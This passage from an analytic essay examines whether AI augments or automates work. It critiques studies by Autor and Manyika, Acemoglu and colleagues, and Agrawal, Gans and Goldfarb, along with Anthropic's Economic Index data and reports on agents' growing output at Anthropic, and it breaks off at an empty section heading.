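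Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight that combines the aircraft's direction, pitch, power and speed into one graphic. The pilot keeps flying the plane, so she stays in practice, and if the display fails during a landing, her hands are already on the controls. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have had fewer damaged tails and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when automatic systems land the plane.

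The comparison shows how a designer might choose between the two approaches for the same task, but it is less conclusive about which is safer. A single accident doesn't show how many accidents autopilots have prevented, and pilots may use automatic landing in worse weather, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Autor and Manyika also liken the display to a phone's navigation app, which is odd because the app picks the route while the display leaves the flying to the pilot.

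They find a similar failure in radiology. In a 2024 study, MIT researchers gave radiologists predictions from CheXpert, an AI tool that read scans better than two-thirds of them. Autor and Manyika write that the radiologists' accuracy declined, although they quote the researchers as saying only that performance did not improve on average. Radiologists often overruled the tool when it was confident and followed it when it was unsure. Autor and Manyika trace the problem to the tool's purpose. Its designers built it to read scans as a radiologist would, but it had no access to the patient's history and couldn't discuss a disagreement, so the doctor could only accept or reject its answer.

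This explanation is plausible, but the example doesn't establish it. The radiologists might have misjudged when to trust the tool even if its designers had meant it as an adviser from the start. A better test would compare similar doctors using two versions of the same system, one that only gives an answer and one that also explains its answer and responds to questions.

Autor and Manyika cite two other medical studies as early signs that collaboration works, but they misdescribe both. They say that doctors in a study of 2,133 cases reviewed AI suggestions before giving a final answer. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) instead took diagnoses that doctors had already entered on an online platform, asked five language models for their own, and merged the lists with a formula that gave more weight to the more accurate sources.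 The merged lists did better than doctors or models alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. This is a good reason to keep consulting doctors, but the doctors in the study never saw the models' suggestions.

The other study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), compared Google's medical chatbot AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in text conversations with actors playing patients. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. Autor and Manyika say that a doctor using AMIE ranked above a doctor working alone on those measures, but AMIE had no doctor's help. The doctors were at a disadvantage, since they don't normally see patients by text chat. Even so, the result is better evidence that a machine might take over part of a consultation than that doctors and machines should share it.

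None of this refutes Autor and Manyika's advice to build for collaboration when full automation is out of reach. They don't think collaboration is better in itself, and say it would be ridiculous to collaborate with a car's transmission. Their advice depends heavily on their forecast that AI would not be ready for full automation in many expert jobs for most of the following decade. As machines become reliable at more tasks, designers following the same reasoning would automate more of them.

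Whether a tool augments a person's reasoning also depends on how that person uses it. Autor and Manyika observe that experts use chatbots to try out ideas, while novices often treat the same chatbots as oracles. A designer can encourage collaboration, for example by making a tool show its sources and how uncertain its answers are, but can't make a tired or inexperienced person read that information.

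### When a better tool doesn't raise wages

Even a tool that makes workers better at their jobs may not raise their pay. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) illustrate this in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* with three imaginary tools that all help aircraft mechanics inspect and repair aircraft or spacecraft.

The first, the Automator, uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through the work, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. The airline then has no reason to pay for a certified mechanic's knowledge. The Assistant advises a trained mechanic on which tests to run, based on photographs and notes she uploads. It helps her diagnose rarer faults and learn faster. Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new field that almost nobody works in yet.

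The Assistant is exactly what Engelbart would have called augmentation, but Acemoglu and colleagues have doubts about it. If it lets beginners do work that only veterans could do before, the veterans face more competition. Liftoff avoids this problem because there are hardly any spacecraft mechanics to compete with. More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types and consider only one of them certain to help workers:

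| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Automating | A robot installs cables | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter lets a technician do a test that once needed several specialists | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those already doing the work |
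| Creating new tasks | Fibre-optic networks need people who can plan and install them | Rises |

The cable stripper shows how a tool that helps people work faster can lower their pay. If every electrician can wire a building in half the time, the price of wiring may fall by more than the amount of work increases, and electricians will earn less. This qualifies Brynjolfsson's claim that workers get more of the gains when technology augments them. But "labour-augmenting" in this table covers only tools that make workers better at tasks they already do, which is narrower than augmentation as defined earlier.

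Acemoglu and colleagues care most about which expertise a machine makes unnecessary. Word processors and AI both automate part of a screenwriter's work. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which could take over storytelling, the skill they were paid for.

The same economists also explain why automation hasn't steadily reduced labour's share of income since the eighteenth century. New kinds of work have kept appearing, and more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But people whose jobs disappear don't always get the new ones. After 1980, automation in the United States mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work went to professionals and managers with more education.

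Acemoglu and colleagues give working examples. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has given its engineers an assistant that drafts maintenance recommendations and translates reports, and reportedly halves the time a report takes. The engineers can correct its drafts. There are no data on whether the engineers earn more as a result, so for now the example supports only the claim that such tools are feasible.

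In *wtf is pro worker ai*, a reply on his newsletter, the University of Toronto economist Gans objects that the category of pro-worker AI is confused. Acemoglu and colleagues want technology to expand what workers can do and also to make their expertise more valuable. But expertise commands a high price partly because few people have it, so a tool that spreads an ability can lower its price. Gans points out that schools do the same thing. Literacy paid very well when few people could read, and universal education ended that advantage, but nobody concludes that teaching people to read is bad for workers.

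The literacy example is a strong argument against holding a tool back because existing experts would lose from it. Acemoglu and colleagues don't quite take that position, since they call levelling tools ambiguous and acknowledge their benefits to newcomers and customers. Gans's other objection is harder to answer. He thinks economists can rarely predict how a technology will affect people from its type, so they should first identify what the market fails to price, as it fails to price pollution. An AI teaching assistant might free teachers for harder work or let schools hire less experienced teachers, and we can't tell which from its design alone.

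### A model of the bicycle for the mind

Gans had already helped to build a more precise account of which human abilities a tool makes more valuable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, turn Jobs's comparison into a mathematical model of someone who improves a piece of work step by step. They distinguish the following abilities:

- **Implementation skill** is how much a person achieves with a given amount of effort, for instance in drawing or calculating.
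- **Opportunity judgement** is the ability to notice that something could be better. The Greek letter γ (gamma) stands for the chance that she spots another improvement.
- **Payoff judgement** is knowing what to do once the facts are in. The letter α (alpha) stands for the chance that, say, a doctor who has made a diagnosis can identify a treatment for it.

Suppose a woman is designing a chair. In each round she has a probability γ of spotting a possible improvement, such as a thinner leg. If she spots one, she makes the change and gains M, which is the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort. She then has the same chance of spotting another. If she doesn't spot one, she stops. Let V be the total she can expect to gain from the whole process. With probability γ she gets M and then faces the same prospects again, which are worth V, so

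V = γ(M + V).

Subtracting γV from both sides gives V(1 − γ) = γM, and therefore

V = γM / (1 − γ).

She can expect to make γ/(1 − γ) improvements, a number that grows quickly as γ gets close to 1. It is 4 when γ is 0.8, 9 when γ is 0.9 and 19 when γ is 0.95. Getting slightly better at seeing what is wrong with a chair can therefore help her more than drawing it much faster.

Next, she gets design software. She works on each improvement until more effort is no longer worth it to her. Because the software already does much of the drawing and calculating, her extra effort adds less than it used to, and she stops sooner. Her net gain M still rises, because she would come out ahead even if she worked as hard as before, and she works less only if that suits her even better.

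The fall in effort follows from how Agrawal and colleagues define a cognitive tool. They assume, rather than observe, that it makes extra effort less worthwhile. That is reasonable for a calculator or a drawing program, but less obviously true of a tool that shows someone how much better her work could be, which might lead her to work harder.

As an illustration with this report's own numbers, suppose the software raises M from 1 to 1.5. V then rises from 4 to 6 for a designer whose γ is 0.8, and from 9 to 13.5 for one whose γ is 0.9. The same improvement in M raises V by 4.5 for the better judge and by 2 for the other. This is what the economists mean when they call opportunity judgement a complement to the tool.

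But suppose that using the software also makes the better designer slightly worse at noticing problems, perhaps because she no longer draws each part herself, and her γ falls from 0.9 to 0.85. V is then 8.5, less than the 9 she achieved without the software. Each improvement is worth 50% more, but she makes fewer than six of them instead of nine. In this example, the software leaves her worse off if her γ falls below about 0.857. If the software instead raised her γ to 0.92 by helping her notice more problems, V would be 17.25.

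The basic model can't represent either change because it holds γ fixed. Agrawal and colleagues say so in a footnote, where they consider only the case in which a tool improves opportunity judgement. They add that a person might then put in more effort in total, since she would have more improvements to work on. Experiments are needed to find out whether tools really weaken people's abilities. The model doesn't depend on the answer, but it shows that the answer could matter a lot, since a small loss of judgement can cancel a large gain in speed.

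### Doctors with better diagnoses

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate payoff judgement with a doctor who must decide which of two equally likely diseases a patient has. More skill and effort make her diagnosis more accurate. She then identifies a treatment with probability α. The patient benefits if she treats the right disease and is worse off if she treats the wrong one. If she identifies no treatment, the diagnosis makes no difference.

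In an invented example, the right treatment is worth 10 and the wrong one −4. If AI raises a doctor's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent, the expected value of treating a patient rises from 5.8 to 8.6, before counting her effort. A doctor who always knows the treatment gains the full 2.8, while one who knows it a quarter of the time gains 0.7. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give such tools first to doctors with the knowledge and authority to act on a diagnosis.

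In this example accuracy always improves, even though the doctor makes less effort. In the general version of the model accuracy can fall, because a tool that makes success more likely for any given effort also leads people to try less, and the lost effort can outweigh the help. When that happens, payoff judgement makes the tool less valuable rather than more, because someone who is good at acting on correct answers loses more when there are fewer of them.

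The doctor still counts this as a gain, because M includes the effort she saves. Her patient might not, because he benefits from an accurate diagnosis but not from her saved effort. The person using a tool and the person affected by it can therefore reasonably disagree about whether it helped. The formula includes the doctor's gains but omits the patient's, unless she cares about them as much as he does.

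### Who gains as tools improve

The model may also explain why AI might at first narrow differences in pay and later widen them. A tool that does part of the implementation saves more effort for people who find implementation hard. Suppose two designers have the same γ of 0.8, but one is half as skilled as the other, so M is 1 for the skilled designer and 0.5 for the other. A modest tool saves the skilled designer 0.2 units of effort per improvement and the other 0.4, because she would have needed twice as much effort to do the same work. In Agrawal and colleagues' wage formula, V then rises from 4 to 4.8 for the skilled designer and from 2 to 3.6 for the other, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.2.

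Differences in opportunity judgement, by contrast, widen the gap in pay as the tool improves. In the earlier illustration, the gap between the designers with γ of 0.8 and 0.9 grew from 5 to 7.5. When workers differ a lot in skill and less in judgement, the gap in pay narrows at first, then widens once the tool is good enough. If they differ only in judgement, it widens from the start.

The early evidence on AI mostly fits the narrowing phase. Agrawal and colleagues cite studies in which less productive call centre workers and less experienced programmers gained the most from AI. They also cite an experiment at a university debating competition, where an AI tool helped weaker debaters speak more clearly and helped stronger ones with credibility and refutation. They suggest that clarity depends on implementation, while credibility and refutation depend on judgement. This is sensible, but the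 experimenters didn't measure implementation and judgement separately. The studies of AI also don't yet show the predicted widening, since most of them compare workers in their existing jobs soon after a tool arrives. The economists think the widening came sooner with computers, because people differed more in judgement than in the routine skills that computers replaced.

Microsoft's Kinect, a game controller that gave scientists an easy way to use machine vision, is better evidence that tools help people with good opportunity judgement. After it appeared, specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who could spot new uses for it benefited. A designer who wanted to help the specialists would have had reason to make the device less easy to use.

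### Why better tools might delay full automation

Agrawal and colleagues ask when a firm would remove the person altogether. They argue that a fully automated system has to run on judgement that somebody specified beforehand. A designer can notice halfway through that her chair needs a different shape, while a machine keeps applying the rules it was given. In their model, the machine therefore has only a fraction of the person's γ and a fraction of her α, but it may be cheaper and more consistent.

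Small losses of opportunity judgement add up, because each improvement the machine misses may also end its search for others. If a person has a γ of 0.9 and the machine's is nine-tenths of that, or 0.81, the person can expect to make 9 improvements and the machine about 4.3. The machine would have to gain more than twice as much from each improvement to match the person.

When a worker's tools improve, the work she does with them becomes more valuable, so a machine working alone must produce more value to justify replacing her. Agrawal and colleagues call this a paradox, since progress in the technology makes full automation less attractive. As past examples of slow automation, they cite cash machines, which led to more jobs in bank branches, and telephone switching, which AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate.

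The result holds only because, in the model, a better tool makes the person using it more productive without improving the automated system. An advance in AI often improves both. A language model that writes better drafts for an editor can also be used to publish without one. If the automated system improves faster than the person with the tool, the paradox disappears.

The argument also depends on the model's assumption that the machine never has better judgement than the person. That assumption suited software that followed fixed rules. But Acemoglu and colleagues, who also favour collaboration, describe current AI as able to improvise from what it has learned. Tu and colleagues found that specialists preferred AMIE's diagnoses and its plans for managing patients' conditions to those of the doctors. In those simulated consultations, the machine was better than the doctors at choosing a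 plan, which is close to what Agrawal and colleagues mean by payoff judgement.

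## The view that augmentation and automation cannot be separated

Brynjolfsson concedes that most technologies both augment and automate, but he thinks firms and governments can still shift the balance toward one. The management researchers Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski doubt that a firm can favour either for long. They argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021) that augmentation and automation each tend to produce the other.

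### How each leads to the other

Raisch and Krakowski start from three business books, one co-written by Brynjolfsson, that say managers can either hand a task to a machine or have people and machines do it together. The books recommend the second option. Raisch and Krakowski accept that managers have this choice for a single task at one moment. Their objection concerns what happens later to that task and to the tasks next to it.

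A firm can automate a routine job such as processing expense claims straight away, because someone can write down the rules. Most of what managers do can't be written down as rules at the start, so experts have to work the rules out with the machine. They give it examples labelled with the right answers, it finds patterns, and they reject any that are coincidental or unfair. After enough rounds the model may be good enough to run without the experts, in which case augmentation was the stage in which the firm learned how to automate the work.

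Symrise, a large fragrance company, went through this process. For two years its master perfumers worked with a system that searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between types of customer and combinations of ingredients. The perfumers confirmed some links, rejected others and added their own. Symrise then judged the model robust enough to come up with ideas for new fragrances by itself.

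This automation changed the perfumers' other tasks. A perfumer now has to enter the customer's wishes and limits into the system, and she often revises them after seeing the results. She chooses one of the proposed formulas using her nose, experience and intuition, then refines it with the machine, sometimes through hundreds of small changes to the doses. So automating one task led to augmentation in the tasks before and after it.

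A firm may also have to go back from automation to augmentation. At JP Morgan Chase, personnel managers worked with a system for a year to find reliable predictors of performance, and the bank then automated its assessment of job candidates. Raisch and Krakowski point out that bankers will increasingly need data-science skills, which were not a factor in the records of past employees. The bank would then have to bring its experts back to rework the model.

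Raisch and Krakowski also argue that favouring either automation or augmentation starts a harmful cycle. A firm that concentrates on automation cuts its costs, so its competitors have to automate too. The firm dismisses its experts or lets them get out of practice, and eventually nobody there knows enough to change the process. If a firm insists on augmentation, each project takes a lot of expert time, people's biases remain, and many projects fail. Managers who have already spent heavily may respond to failure by spending more. Raisch and Krakowski advise firms to alternate deliberately between the two and to keep people responsible for the whole process.

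The automation cycle is the more convincing of the two, and it resembles what Autor and Manyika say about pilots who rarely fly by hand. For the augmentation cycle, Raisch and Krakowski rely on research about managers who keep funding failing projects, and they don't describe a firm that got stuck this way. Their two company cases, taken from other people's published accounts, show that augmentation can lead to automation, but not how often it does.

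The argument about neighbouring tasks also assumes that machines can't do those tasks. Raisch and Krakowski argued in 2021 that they couldn't, partly because a machine can only do the specific task it was trained for. That is no longer true, since a single language model can now interpret a customer's brief, propose options and rank them. They also argued that people must set the objectives because machines have no purposes of their own. That reason is still more convincing, but people who only set objectives may have much less to do than the perfumers have.

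### Why the label depends on the task

Even if Raisch and Krakowski are right, the distinction may still be useful, just as the distinction between day and night is useful to drivers even though each gradually turns into the other. Raisch and Krakowski call automation and augmentation "distinct activities", and they need the distinction to explain how one led to the other at Symrise. Their argument gives a firm a good reason not to commit permanently to either automation or augmentation. It is a weaker objection to Brynjolfsson's tax proposal, which only has to change the average of many decisions.

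An ordinary tool can clearly augment and automate at once, as the navigation app does, and this is a bigger problem for the distinction than borderline cases are. A spelling checker automates a subtask, because the writer no longer has to look for misspelled words. It also augments the writer, who produces a cleaner letter in less time. If her employer used to pay a proofreader mainly to catch such mistakes, the program may also replace the proofreader.

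Autor and Manyika claim that AI can't both automate a task and collaborate on it. Their claim still holds in this example, but only once someone has decided what counts as the task, which the software doesn't determine.

Saying that a tool "augments people" is therefore incomplete, like saying that a town is "nearby" without saying what it is near. A defender of the distinction can easily fix this by naming the person and the task, and doing so would probably resolve many disagreements. The problem is harder to fix in statistics, because measuring what share of AI use is augmentation requires choosing a unit to count, and a different unit could give a different answer.

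### Grading an insulin pump

Engineers who study cockpits and control rooms found a way round this problem long before chatbots, by grading the parts of a system separately. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each one to a different degree. For choosing an action, they used a scale of ten levels:

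1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
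10. It acts without any reference to the person.

A spelling checker that offers three replacements for a word is at level 3, while a phone that changes the word as someone types is at about level 7.

An insulin pump shows why it helps to grade each function. People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin because their bodies don't make it, and too much or too little can be dangerous. Many now wear a "hybrid closed-loop" system, which connects a glucose sensor to a pump through software. Between meals, the system adjusts the background dose itself. Before a meal, the wearer estimates the carbohydrate in it, and the software suggests a dose for her to accept or change.

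| Function | Background insulin | Mealtime insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the sensor measures glucose every few minutes | Medium: the sensor measures glucose, but the wearer estimates the carbohydrate |
| Analysing it | High: the software forecasts her glucose | High: the software calculates how much insulin the meal requires |
| Choosing an action | Level 7 or 8: the software changes the dose and displays the change | Level 5: the software suggests a dose and waits for her approval |
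| Carrying it out | High: the pump delivers the insulin | High: the pump delivers the insulin once she approves |

These grades are more informative than either label. They show that the wearer still has to count carbohydrates and approve doses, and that a bad estimate at the start will make the result wrong even if the later calculation is correct. Assigning the grades also takes some judgment. For example, background insulin could belong at level 7 or level 8, depending on whether a display she may not look at counts as informing her.

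But the table has no row for setting the target. The manufacturer, her doctor or she herself has chosen the glucose range that the software steers towards. A lower target may protect her better from long-term damage but leave less margin before her glucose falls dangerously low. Someone has to judge how to balance those risks before any of the four functions begins. So even a careful description of who does what can leave out who decided what the system should aim for.

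### Counting conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has tried to measure augmentation and automation on a large scale. Its Economic Index uses Claude to sort samples of people's conversations with Claude into five types, which *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) defines in a footnote.

Two of the five types of conversation count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user automates a task but gives Claude feedback as needed. The other three types count as augmentation. In "task iteration", the user and Claude work on something together over several rounds. In "learning", the user asks for information or an explanation. In "validation", the user asks for feedback on their own work. Some conversations fit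 none of the five types.

Anthropic also studies requests that reach Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use Claude. A shop might use the API to sort thousands of customer emails without anyone opening a chat window.

| Data from | Chat | API | What changed in the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% augmentation, 41% automation | Not yet included | |
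| August 2025 | About 47% augmentation, 49% automation | 77% automation | API traffic added |
| November 2025 | 52% augmentation, 45% automation | About 75% automation | A newer Claude model sorts the conversations |
| February 2026 | Augmentation up slightly | Automation down sharply | Claude Code makes up much more of the API sample |
| Spring 2026 | No overall split in the main text | No overall split in the main text | Continuous sampling; chat combined with Cowork |

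In chat, automation overtook augmentation in August 2025, mostly because directive conversations had grown from 27 to 39 per cent of the total since January. By November they had fallen back to 32 per cent. Appel and colleagues still think the long-run trend is towards automation, because its share was higher in November than in January. But that share rose by four percentage points over the ten months, and it fluctuated by more than that in between.

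Changes in method could account for some of these movements. Between August and November, Anthropic replaced the model that sorts the conversations. Appel and colleagues say that such changes usually have modest effects, but the shift they report is only four or five points. Each report until spring 2026 also drew on a single week. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of chat conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

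The API figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic first reported in September 2025 that 77 per cent of business use through the API was automated. But each API record contains only one request and one response, even if it comes from the middle of a long exchange. A programmer might correct Claude ten times, but the sorting model would classify each round separately, so some collaboration will look like automation.

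Coding also moved from chat to the API as people took up Claude Code, an agent (a program that carries out many-step jobs with little supervision). Claude Code breaks one job into many small requests, and the Index counts each separately. In its report on the February data, Anthropic (2026) describes a sharp fall in API automation but only a slight rise in API augmentation. If both are right, more records must have fitted neither group. The fall may therefore reflect a change in what Anthropic counted more than a change in how people worked.

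In its newest Index report, which uses data from spring 2026, Anthropic says that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI". It now combines data from chat with data from Cowork, a product that can work on long tasks by itself. Anthropic still sorts conversations into automation and augmentation, but mostly uses the labels to compare groups of users.

The Index offers a partial test of Raisch and Krakowski's claim that working with a machine leads to automation. If they are right, people might delegate more as they gain experience. In the February data, however, people who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and gave fewer directive instructions than newer users. Anthropic dropped its earlier guess that experienced users would automate more. But early users may differ from later ones in other ways, and those who were disappointed have left.

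Anthropic found a different pattern among its own staff. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 people. Many said they started with simple tasks and gradually handed over harder ones. They kept most tasks involving design or "taste" for themselves, but were reconsidering that boundary as the models improved. This fits Raisch and Krakowski's view better, though both findings could be true. A person may hand over the tasks she has mastered with Claude and bring it harder ones to work on together, and her chats would still look like augmentation.

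### What the labels record

The five definitions classify a conversation by what the user asks for and how much she and Claude go back and forth, not by who exercised judgement. Suppose a lawyer spends a morning deciding what settlement her client should offer, then gives Claude every term and asks for a letter, which she sends. The conversation is directive, so it counts as automation, although she made all the important decisions before it began. Now suppose a man asks Claude to explain fixed and variable mortgages, reads that a fixed rate would suit someone like him, and signs up for one. The conversation counts as learning, and so as augmentation, although he accepted Claude's conclusion without weighing it.

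A reader can't settle such cases from the transcript, because much of the thinking happens before the first message or after the last one. For example, the lawyer may rewrite the letter, or the man may talk to his bank and change his mind.

Feedback loops are hard to classify even when the whole exchange is visible. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Anthropic counts this as automation, although the user has read a draft, found the tone wrong and said what she wants instead, which takes a little judgement about how to treat the recipient. If she had discussed the wording with Claude for longer, the same email might have counted as task iteration, a form of augmentation.

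Anthropic recognises part of this problem. Since January 2026 it has also reported how much decision-making users leave to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5 that it calls AI autonomy. Appel and colleagues give the example of a request for a paragraph in French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. In their data for November 2025, API use was much more automated than chat, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average.

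The form of an interaction is still a clue to how much the person delegated. In the spring 2026 data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also scored 0.37 points higher on autonomy across all tasks, and Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of that difference to people delegating more of the same kinds of work. But the number of prompts is an imperfect measure of delegation, because a single prompt can contain a detailed outline and 13 rounds can consist largely of "try again". The autonomy score has some of the same weakness, since Claude assigns it by reading the same transcripts.

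These labels matter outside Anthropic because Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used them in their payroll study, which found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where AI automates work. The objection about judgement doesn't undermine that result, because an employer deciding how many people to hire may care much more about how much back-and-forth a task requires than about who did the thinking. Anthropic makes a similar assumption when it measures how exposed jobs are to AI, counting automated use fully and augmentation at half.

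When Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their conversations, those with more automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and four other aspects of work. Enthusiasts may delegate more, so this doesn't show that delegating makes people better off. It also doesn't contradict the payroll study because, as with the spelling checker, the person who hands over a task may not be the person who used to be paid for it.

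*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Human Agency Scale, which grades tasks by how much human involvement they need. At H1, an AI agent does the task entirely by itself. At H3, the person and the agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent can't work without continuous human involvement. The researchers asked 1,500 American workers how much involvement they wanted in 844 tasks from 104 occupations, and asked AI experts how much was technically necessary. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often wanted equal partnership.

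This scale has two advantages over the Index. Each rating applies to a named task in a named occupation, so the unit of analysis is fixed, and the ratings don't depend on how many messages people exchange. But they reflect what workers want and what experts think is possible, rather than what users did, which the Index records. The expert ratings also date from early 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

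The scale also measures how much a person is involved, but not what she contributes. A clerk who must correct an agent's typing errors all day would be at H5. A director who chooses the goal, approves one plan and lets the agent carry it out might be at H2, although she made the most important decision. Licklider would have called the clerk part of a "humanly extended machine" and the director a partner, which almost reverses their order on the scale.

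### When agents write more than people can read

Licklider's distinction is relevant again because firms are rearranging jobs around AI agents. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles. One approach was to move jobs "toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish", a phrase from the study that Cawley (2026) used in a TechRadar headline. Those tasks could be setting goals or filling gaps in what AI can do, and the word "yet" suggests that they will keep changing.

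Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person rose, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent 80 per cent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond.

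The researchers estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote by converting the output into words and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the weekly figures by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The engineering and research figure is equivalent to more than six million words and exceeds the 168 hours in a week.

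The estimate shows that when an engineer approves an agent's work, she usually can't have read everything behind it. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's employees supervise their agents badly, since much of an agent's output is intermediate work and nobody needs to read all of it. A manager doesn't read every line her staff write either. Anthropic is also an extreme case, and it sells these agents. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before the company's expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026).

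The study fits Raisch and Krakowski's argument that automating one task creates human work in the next. Employees now do more of what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as writing instructions for groups of agents and checking their progress. Meta-work grew from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' interactive Claude sessions. One product design team used to write short text for the company's website. After Claude took over that writing in the spring, the team began writing prompts and tests for Claude. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical expertise.

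But employees are also automating parts of the meta-work. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and agents that review one another's output. An employee who uses them may still approve every important decision, which would be level 5 on Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's scale. But the sorting agent has already influenced which decisions she regards as important, and she has no time to check the rest.

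## The view that the contrast leaves out changes in human judgement

An agent that sorts requests can affect an employee's sense of what is important, an effect that neither "augmentation" nor "automation" describes. The two terms distinguish cases by who does the task. Even when that stays the same, the machine can change what the person notices, how she weighs it, what she wants and what she can still do without help.

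### Four changes in a person who stays in charge

A tool can change what people notice. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen describe an experimental design program trained on 50,000 pictures of shoes. The user roughly sketches a sole or an outline, and the program fills in a realistic shoe. Carter and Nielsen point out that most people think of shoes in terms like "Size 11, black". Someone who plays with the program may begin to notice how a different sole makes the whole shoe look sleeker. She may also overlook designs unlike anything on sale, because the program adjusts every sketch towards the shoes in the pictures.

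A tool can also change how much weight someone gives to facts she already knew. Suppose a diner uses an app that displays the calories in each dish. She knew the pie was richer than the soup, but now she sees a difference of 600 calories. The app has no figure for how much she would enjoy the pie, so she may give calories more weight simply because they come as a number.

A tool might change what someone wants. Suppose a man opens a video app to learn how to fix his bicycle. Over the next month it recommends videos about racing, and he ends up wanting a bicycle that costs ten times as much as his own. He chose to watch every video. A friend who races could have had the same effect, so the change isn't necessarily bad. But his aims have changed, even though he hasn't handed any task over to the app.

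A final example is a driver who moves to a new city and follows a navigation app for three years. She always arrives on time, but when her phone dies one evening, she can't find her way home from the office. She never learned the streets, so this isn't a case of losing a skill she once had.

A defender of the distinction could reply that noticing is a task, and that the shoe program automates part of it. This reply covers noticing, and perhaps weighing, but not the man's new wish, because wanting something isn't a task. It also doesn't cover the driver's ignorance of the streets, which remains after the task is over.

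These examples show only that such changes are possible. Finding out how common they are takes experiments on reasoning and studies of deskilling.

### Guest's three relations

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest has proposed names for what the usual contrast misses. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, defines AI very broadly, as any relationship in which a device seems to do some of people's mental work, so even an abacus can count. She then sorts these relationships mainly by what they do to human thinking:

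- **Replacement** is neutral. The device does the work, and the person's own abilities typically stay as they were.
- **Enhancement** is beneficial. The person typically gains a skill, as people who learn to use an abacus do.
- **Displacement** is harmful. The device crowds out the person's own mental work, and she typically loses a skill or never acquires it.

Guest's main example is a calculator. A child who can read numbers and press the buttons, but hasn't learned to add, can use it to avoid learning. If a sum is too big for the display, she is stuck, whereas someone who knew how to add could do it in parts. For the child, the calculator is mostly displacement. An adult who already knows arithmetic gets her answers faster and keeps her skills. Guest labels the adult's case inconsistently, as "likely enhancement" in one passage and as replacement in a table, since the adult learns nothing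 new. In a footnote she allows that skill at long division may fade, "but we tolerate this".

The example is a good one because the calculator does the adding for both the child and the adult. Asking only who performs the addition therefore misses why schools keep calculators away from young children.

Guest does not distinguish between users of generative AI as she did with users of the calculator. She classes language models used for essays, image generators used for art and chatbots used for company all as displacement. That may be right for a pupil who hands in a generated essay, but a novelist who asks for criticism of a finished chapter is more like the adult with the calculator. So are the programmers in Requarth's essay who kept learning because they used AI to check their understanding.

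Another problem is that the definition includes harm. We must already know that something is harmful before we can call it displacement, so the label can't be evidence of harm. Guest also applies the word to the electronic computers that replaced human ones, such as the women who calculated trajectories at NASA. In that case the harm fell on the people whose work disappeared, rather than on the machines' users.

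### Abacuses, calculators and typefaces

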